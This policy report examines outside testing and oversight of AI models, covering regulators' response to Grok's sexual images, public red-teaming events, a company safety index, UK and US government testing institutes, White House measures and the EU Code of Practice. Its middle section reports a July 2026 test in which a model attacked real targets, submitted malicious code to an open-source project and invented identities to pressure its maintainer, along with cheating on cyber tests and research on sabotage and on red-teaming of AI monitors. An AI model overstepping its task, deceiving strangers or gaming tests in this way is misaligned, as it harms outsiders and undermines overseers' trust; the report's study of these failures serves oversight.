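The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, the day AI Forensics published, and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Its notice, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), cited "widespread reports" about Grok and named neither group.

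Ofcom then used its legal power to demand information from X, and in February and March its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). A campaign group could run much the same test but, unlike Ofcom, could not fine X for giving incomplete answers to its questions.

Using these powers, Ofcom found a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. Some users who had not proved their age could still open pornography that X was supposed to block. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, without making a finding on X's duties to children.

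The investigation was still open at that point, and Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Later that month, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that the risks "seem to have materialised". The outside counts support this, but the Commission must also establish whether X properly assessed and dealt with the risk, and for that it depends mainly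 on X's own records.

Some of those records are public. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission's case was still pending on 3 December.

The Commission has given outside research more weight in another case. It preliminarily found that Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram was "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) concludes that platforms must now engage with independent research. Sarah K writes for CCDH, which benefits if regulators take that view. But if the Commission applies the same reasoning to X, the company could not safely leave studies like CCDH's out of its next risk report.

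In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, the day after CCDH published. They took their figure from a different analysis, which had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026). CCDH's estimate is equivalent to more than 11,000 an hour. The attorneys general also cited reports of "thousands" of images of children in minimal attire, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. AI Forensics, which used the same phrase, had found 30 in its sample, so the larger figure must come from scaling up that count or from another source.

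The attorneys general asked xAI how it planned to remove Grok's ability to make such images, delete those already made, act against users who had created illegal ones, and let people stop Grok from editing their pictures. They doubted that X's changes had solved the problem. California's attorney general had opened a separate investigation on 14 January.

Other governments acted before any group had estimated a total. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January after two members of parliament raised the issue, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. AI Forensics later gave French regulators material suspected of showing minors, which is the most direct use of a group's evidence in the case.

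The worst material was also the hardest for regulators to reach. In February Ofcom decided that xAI, unlike X, fell outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. AI Forensics had pointed out in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and apps either. It urged the EU's AI Office to investigate xAI under the code of practice for general-purpose models, whose safety chapter xAI had signed. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of the old ones.

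### What outsiders can and cannot see

Like independent researchers, CCDH and AI Forensics did not need xAI's permission to collect public posts or publish their findings. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates media and technology for families, tested Grok as a product and judged it unsafe for teenagers. Such work still carries risks. Klasfeld's *Saturday Rewind* (2026) describes how CCDH had already faced a lawsuit from Musk's side and US sanctions against its chief executive over earlier work.

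Outsiders could make these counts because Grok's replies on X were public by default. A private chatbot with a similar fault might produce just as many images, but outsiders would have nothing to sample. AI Forensics' 2,000 conversations show that Grok's website could produce explicit material, but not how often it did, because only xAI knows the total number of conversations.

Outside groups also struggle to explain why a fault exists. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated wording, so a simple filter could have blocked many of them. The Centre could not tell from the requests whether xAI had considered such a filter and rejected it. Internal documents that reached the press suggest one explanation, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

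### Public red-teaming events

Companies have sometimes invited the public to attack their models. The best-known event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. Rumman Chowdhury's Humane Intelligence helped run it. In sessions of less than an hour, about 2,200 people tried to make eight models misbehave. They held more than 17,000 conversations, and judges accepted about 2,700 (roughly 15%) as successful attacks.

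That success rate is weak evidence of how dangerous the models were. Participants chose from set challenges that varied widely in difficulty, and many had little practice. The organisers did not tell them which company's model they were attacking, so customers could not learn from the event which products to avoid. The event was more useful for showing that people without specialist training could find faults, and for giving companies a large collection of attacks to study.

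Later events were smaller and more specialised. In 2024 about 500 people at DEF CON tested a single open model and reported its flaws for payment. Later that year Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence brought in testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in several languages, which English-speaking testers would probably miss. For all these events, organisers and developers had to agree on the models and the rules, whereas AI Forensics could start work on Grok as soon as it noticed a problem.

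### Grading companies on paper

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, using public material and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition, called Summer 2026, in July.

The index has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how a company prepares for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. The indicators range from scores on safety benchmarks to a company's policy on whistleblowers. Three deal with outside testing: whether experts independently review the company's evaluations, whether outsiders test a model before release, and whether the company pays people who find flaws.

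The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June and sent it to seven reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yi Zeng of Renmin University in China, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth campaign group Encode. Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise, from A+ (worth 4.3 points) to F (worth 0), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score.

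No company scored above C+. Anthropic came first overall and led every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led. Existential safety was the weakest area, with no grade above D+. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

The Summer edition praises OpenAI for working with a range of outside testers and Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. It recommends that Google DeepMind adopt an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. The last column of this table comes from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, Winter 2025, which lists who tested each company's main model at the time and on what terms.

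| Company | Overall grade, Summer 2026 | Risk assessment, Summer 2026 | Outside testing before release, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research; could publish after company review |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Nine named testers; at most three weeks; needed approval to publish pre-release results |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | Unnamed testers; three to five weeks; Google's staff wrote the reports |
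| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | None mentioned |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | A Chinese state research academy; free to publish after release |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | None mentioned |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | Unnamed testers; more than five weeks; could publish after company review |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | None mentioned |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Not in that edition |

Small differences between the grades mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one reviewer had raised one of OpenAI's area grades by a full letter, the company would probably have kept its C+. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators since the previous edition. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and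 that letting them set their own weights makes the grades somewhat less consistent. It responds that the reviewers grade against absolute standards, and it publishes the evidence they used.

Some indicators measure a company's opinions more than its safety practices. One records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could run excellent tests and still disagree with that policy. Another records whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire.

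The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. Answering does not seem decisive, though, because Z.ai, which answered, scored nearly the same as Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor practices from limited disclosure. It says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences, and it has added background on Chinese law so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies by Western disclosure habits.

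The institute also has to assume that companies' official statements are true. For the Winter 2025 edition, xAI reported that outsiders had tested a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks. As reported, this was longer than OpenAI had given anyone with GPT-5. xAI did not name the testers, so nobody could ask them what they had examined. xAI's answer may have been accurate, since people can test a chatbot thoroughly for weeks without trying its image tool.

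## Government institutes testing with companies in the United Kingdom and the United States

The Future of Life Institute had to rely on xAI's account of tests that nobody else could examine. Government institutes can run such tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some of the most capable models before release. But they need companies to agree to the tests, and they can't stop a company from releasing a model.

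### How the UK institute tests models

AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24 and gets them through voluntary arrangements. AISI lists continuing collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and a partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it can also switch off the filters that developers put around their models, as a "trusted testing partner".

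AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, explained the institute's approach. The institute concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and accepted that this could miss other dangerous systems. It tested whether a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, manipulate people's beliefs, or act alone in ways that limit human control. It also tested how well the model's safeguards held up.

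Because time before a launch is short, the institute planned to test in stages. It would start with automated tests, which would take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. If these showed a worrying jump in ability, staff would spend another one to two weeks on tests tailored to the model, with some expert red-teaming. A large jump would lead to several weeks of deeper work, possibly including studies of how much better people do a task with the model's help.

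Suppose Ferrant gives the institute Ferrant-3 three weeks before launch. The institute could finish the automated tests and probably the tailored ones, but not the deeper work unless Ferrant postponed the launch. The most worrying models need the most time, but the institute cannot make a developer wait. It also did not know how often the quick tests would miss a danger that slower ones would find.

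The institute said the science was too young for its tests to certify that a model is safe, so a developer that cites a government test as proof of safety claims more than the institute does. The institute was also far from being able to claim that it could get everything out of a model that a determined attacker could.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it was red-teaming the systems frontier companies use to monitor AI internally. It had also tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Its cyber tests had become long simulated attacks on whole networks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one from start to finish.

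AISI also tests models after release, including Chinese models that anyone can download, which it can test without permission. It found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the same cyber abilities as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Measuring this gap helps governments estimate how soon abilities now found only in closed models will be available to everyone.

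AISI gives developers feedback, for example on attacks that got past their safeguards. It also publishes blog posts and papers on selected models, including some findings that embarrass its partners. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay its release, so the developer decides whether a bad result changes a launch.

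### The July 2026 test that reached real people

Realistic tests of dangerous abilities can put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published an account a week later.

AISI ran a simulated hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

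Mythos 5 acted against real targets in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These numbers are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to believe that it could not finish without going beyond the task's limits.

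AISI was partly responsible. It had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do at their best, which was common practice among evaluators. But it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and the test had no purpose-built monitoring. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved.

On 21 July the institute reported that it had found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability. OpenAI disclosed a security incident of its own the same day, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Both reports were good reasons to check the controls on a test whose first harmful actions came four days later, although neither showed that a model would invent people to deceive a stranger.

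The test conditions do not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because in some runs it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Researchers at the institute later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

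Anthropic's first statements focused on the testing. The company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed out that the model had run without cyber safeguards and with deliberate internet access. In October, the company published its own analysis, which called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) also describes the conduct as severe overreach.

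AISI (2026) accepted in its October follow-up that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Both positions can be right, since AISI should have contained the model and Anthropic should not have supplied one that would deceive strangers to finish a task. The maintainer had not agreed to any of this, yet AISI's own account gives human vigilance much of the credit for preventing harm.

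It is unclear whether the institute, Anthropic or both would have been liable if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged someone's systems. The Record reported that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment across the industry.

AISI said that the models it tested were not commercially available in those configurations. This offers limited reassurance about Mythos 5, because the missing safety filters were not unique to the test. iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited customers for defensive security work without the filters built into its public model, Fable 5, though those customers may have much tighter controls on what the model can reach.

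The institute has since been adding tighter network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It also searched around 40,000 transcripts of past tests for behaviour it might have missed, and planned for METR, a non-profit, to review its work independently.

Private evaluators face the same danger. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment let Claude models reach the internet and break into real systems. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate them, giving METR access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

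### The American institute

CAISI, known as the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It is the government's main point of contact for the AI industry and organises voluntary tests, does research with companies and develops best practices, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). The agreements with these three companies date from 5 May 2026 and cover tests before release. CAISI already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI.

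The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Late that year they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Like AISI, CAISI is limited to testing what companies agree to show it. The US government has also given other agencies the lead on testing models' hacking ability.

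### What the White House asks of developers

In 2026 the Trump administration produced an executive order, a testing framework and an accord with companies. The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The framework is secret, and outsiders know about it from the order and from press reports, including Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). President Trump posted the accord online, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms.

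| | Executive Order 14409 (2 June) | Testing framework (August) | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has joined | Nobody signs; Trump's order instructs federal agencies | The White House announced no agreement after its August meeting with companies | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| What companies can or should do | Ask whether a model has advanced hacking ability, then give the government up to 30 days' access | Give the government early access to closed models | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and oversight by an independent board committee |
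| Role of outside evaluators | None, though agencies may share assessments with researchers | None announced | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work |
| Legal duty on companies | None | None | None |

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of cyber ability. The order does not set up tests of whether models help with biological weapons or deceive, and it does not mention CAISI. The agencies in charge must consult NIST when they design the scheme, but the NSA's director need not consult it when deciding whether a model is covered.

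In the order's text, the 30 days come before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports often described them as coming before public release. These partners are organisations that would get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They receive the model to defend themselves with it, and the order does not require them to evaluate it.

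*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the order's deadline and discussed it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. The White House reportedly accepted their request to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference during development.

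The framework reportedly excludes open models, which is a serious gap. If open models catch up with closed models' cyber abilities in four to seven months, as AISI found, the framework would only delay the spread of some dangerous abilities. The government can still test an open model after release, but nobody can recall the model by then.

The accord covers more risks than the order, since its internal controls should also address biological and chemical threats and models that enter other systems unintentionally. It is the only one of the three documents that calls for an outside evaluator, but Mascellino's account mentions no rule on who qualifies, what the evaluator may see or whether anyone may publish the findings. The evaluator reports to a committee of the company's own board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop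 standards, so they may settle some of these points later.

### The case for self-policing

The Trump administration argues that government should help companies rather than direct them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits the private sector with American leadership in AI and contrasts the order with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". A White House official told Curi that companies know the most about AI and should agree among themselves on what they want. The official said that if companies are so worried, they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models".

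When the six companies signed the accord, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and called the document morally binding. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start". The accord's text leaves room for later laws.

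Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them run many of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them judge their own results. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that people inside OpenAI had warned about safety months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. If that is right, OpenAI's staff had the knowledge the official described, but its executives did not act on it. An outside evaluator would have helped only if it had learned of the warnings and told someone who could overrule those executives.

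Another problem with the official's suggestion that worried companies should slow down is that a company doing so alone may lose customers to competitors.

Eleven days before the accord, Henry Papadatos, executive director of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing voluntarily, such as OpenAI's plan for reporting incidents, was good, "but it's only based on their goodwill". His objection still applies because the accord added promises but no penalties. A company that drops its outside evaluator would get bad publicity and perhaps displease the president, but it would not break any law.

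Secrecy causes a separate problem. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, since attackers could use them to improve their own systems, but less reason to hide who takes part or how a developer can appeal. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August asking about appeals and the role of independent experts. They requested a public answer with a classified annex if necessary, which would keep only the sensitive part secret.

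The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the agency set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would go unlabelled and no qualified outsider would be able to notice. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives none and so nobody can tell whether the government has chosen them fairly.

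The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by the non-profit MITRE, for the assessments. These centres already have secure buildings, cybersecurity experience and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on developers' money. They would check the evaluation standards, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time and money.

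The plan would probably catch technical mistakes, and it would keep secrets safe. It would do less to protect testing from political pressure because these centres, though independent of AI companies, already work for the government agencies whose judgements they would check.

### What state testers have and what they lack

Government evaluators have information about weapons and hostile governments that they cannot share with universities or campaign groups. AISI describes this as their particular advantage, and has chosen to work on subjects where it can use that information.

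State testers also have no model to sell and do not depend on developers' fees. That makes them more independent than contractors, but governments have their own interests. Executive Order 14409 aims to make AI secure, but also to strengthen American AI companies and use their best models for cyber defence. An agency that wants early use of a model may hesitate to recommend holding it back. AISI, like METR, also needs companies' goodwill to get access to their next models, although its public criticism of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models suggests that this has not silenced it.

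Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model, but governments can pressure companies in other ways. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. Officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company re-released them. In July officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to one of its cyber models.

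After that, a company might reasonably doubt how voluntary the testing is. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial government machinery. Campus Technology adds that federal contracts and research funding could make participation hard to refuse. Such pressure can work quickly, but it gives companies little certainty. Export controls are a trade power, and a developer cannot look up which test score would lead the government to use them. A law requiring testing could set out the standard and give the company a right of appeal.

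Political decisions can change a testing scheme before it starts. Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The proposed review period fell from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. But both the May draft and the final order ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

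Based on AISI's 2024 timings, 30 days would cover the automated tests and the tailored ones that follow, but probably not the deeper testing of a model that alarmed the testers. Ninety days would have covered all three stages. The American tests deal only with cyber ability and may need less time, but outsiders cannot check this while the method is classified.

Political control is less visible in Britain, but AISI is still part of a government department. It published an account of its own mistakes within a week of the July incident, which is more than many private evaluators or developers have done. When Scientific American reported the incident in *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute declined interviews and the government made no staff available to comment. An independent evaluator can decide for itself whether to answer a journalist's questions, unless its contract with a developer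 forbids it.

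## The European Union's Code of Practice and its outside evaluators

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models and can demand access to them, whereas the British and American institutes can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and gives developers of the most capable models extra duties. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign it promise, among other things, to have independent outsiders test their models.

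### How the Code relates to the Act

The extra duties cover models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could lead to large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models have had to assess and reduce these risks since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026.

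The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns that general duty into detailed commitments. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance and offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance by other means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

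The detailed rule on outside evaluators is in the Code, so a developer that has not signed could try to convince the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, that its own tests were enough. It might not succeed, because the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls outside evaluators "a key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risk under the Act.

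### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, signatories must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires qualified independent evaluators to test for each risk in addition to the developer's own staff.

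A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, called the safe reference model. The older model must have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also know the older model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. The new model must offer no materially different way of causing harm, score no higher on tests of general ability and of the particular risk, and have no known differences likely to increase that risk. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

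The other exception applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. The developer can then go ahead without an outside test, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose Ferrant has signed the Code. Its older model, Ferrant-2, passed the full assessment. Ferrant now wants to release Ferrant-3 and, a few months later, a smaller, cheaper version called Ferrant-3 Mini.

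| | Ferrant-3, compared with Ferrant-2 | Ferrant-3 Mini, compared with Ferrant-3 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, out of 100 | 74, up from 58 | 61, down from 74 |
| Practice networks broken into, out of 50 | 19, up from 6 | 8, down from 19 |
| New ways to cause harm | Can carry out a whole attack alone | None |
| Safeguards | Updated | Same as Ferrant-3 |
| Outside evaluators needed | Yes | No |

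Ferrant-3 clearly needs an outside test for cyberattacks. It probably needs one for the other three risks too, because the comparison covers general ability. Even if its biology score had stayed the same, Ferrant could not skip the outside biology test, because a 16-point rise in general ability is not minor. If Ferrant runs a 20-day public call and then gives evaluators 20 days to test, it has to start at least eight weeks before launch. If no qualified evaluator comes forward, Ferrant can launch with a wider safety margin, but the Code has no formula for how much wider.

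For Ferrant-3 Mini, Ferrant sends the AI Office a written justification and no outsider has to test the model. Outside testing would probably be required if Ferrant let anyone download Mini, because users could then remove the safeguards, which would create a new way to cause harm.

The first exception is sensible, since testing every small variant would use up evaluators' time for little benefit. But Ferrant makes the comparison itself, and the reference model does not need to have been tested by an outsider. If Ferrant had released Ferrant-3 without an outside test because it could not find an evaluator, it could apparently still use Ferrant-3 as the reference for Mini, and no outsider would have tested either model.

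### Who qualifies and what access they get

Evaluators must know the risk well, have experience testing models, keep their systems secure and agree to protect confidential information. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code does not specify whether an ordinary fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. A firm that earned most of its income from Ferrant would surely fail the test, but one that earned a tenth might not.

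On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. The experts suggested clarifying parts of it, including how to score financial and management independence. Public scores would be useful because the developer currently chooses its evaluator and only has to explain the choice to the AI Office.

The Code says evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to the model's inner workings, the probabilities it assigns to words, its chain of thought and a helpful-only version. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power and engineering support. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass the test.

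But the word "appropriate" leaves developers wide discretion, and Charnock and colleagues criticised the Code in January 2026 for not specifying what the word means in practice. The Code gives 20 business days for most tests only as an example, so a shorter period does not prove a breach. OpenAI, for instance, gave GPT-5's testers three weeks at most.

After releasing a model, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe". They may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow rules such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A developer's disclosure procedure can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases.

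This would give Ines, the doctoral student whose account Ferrant suspended, something close to the safe harbour that researchers have requested since 2024. But Ferrant would select applicants using criteria it had written and published itself. If it rejected Ines and she kept testing through an ordinary account, the promise would not clearly protect her.

### What evaluators may publish

The 30-day limit applies to evaluators who get free access after release, and those who test a model beforehand have no equivalent right. The developer must include any available outside report in its Model Report, where it explains to the AI Office why it considers the model safe enough to release. Evaluators control the publication of their findings only within existing confidentiality agreements, which can take away most of that control. OpenAI's 2025 contracts did so by requiring the company's approval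 to publish.

The AI Office sees far more than the public. The developer must send the Office its Model Report by the day of release, though it can sometimes take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. Only national security law can justify redactions. The report has to include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each, and explain how the outside evaluators' findings affected the decision to release. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial information, which the developer has to publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

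Under the Code, an outside evaluator cannot stop a release. Signatories promise not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they write the criteria and make the judgement themselves. If Ferrant's evaluator reports that the safeguards are weak and Ferrant disagrees, only the Commission can overrule Ferrant.

### The Commission's powers over models

| Power | What the Commission had announced by early December 2026 |
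|---|---|
| Demand information and documents (Article 91) | Several requests, the first on 24 August |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | No evaluation |
| Require a developer to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | No such order |
| Fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No fine |

Under the fines WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes, Ferrant could have to pay €600 million if it had a turnover of €20 billion. A company can also be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

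Article 92, the most important provision for outside testing, lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, and the developer could not end their contract. The EU has not yet used outside evaluators of this kind on a frontier model.

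The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise the AI Office. Panel members can formally alert the Office when they suspect that a model poses a risk at EU level, and an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work so far and mentions no formal alert.

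The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers when talks are not sufficient. Talks are quicker and let engineers speak more freely, but the public cannot tell whether a company changed anything as a result.

### How academics and campaigners take part

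Independent experts led the drafting of the Code over nine months. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was one of the Safety and Security chapter's three chairs. Its six vice-chairs included Anka Reuel, who led the study of who evaluates AI's social impacts, and Markus Anderljung, who helped propose the ASPIRE framework. Companies and campaign groups commented on several drafts. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder. The final appendix no longer names the AI Office as a tester. The chairs wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but still considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

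Outsiders now have several ways to influence enforcement. Some academics sit on the scientific panel. An Advisory Forum has both commercial and non-commercial members. In November it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-liberties group, as one of its two co-chairs. Evaluators can apply to join the AI Office's workshops.

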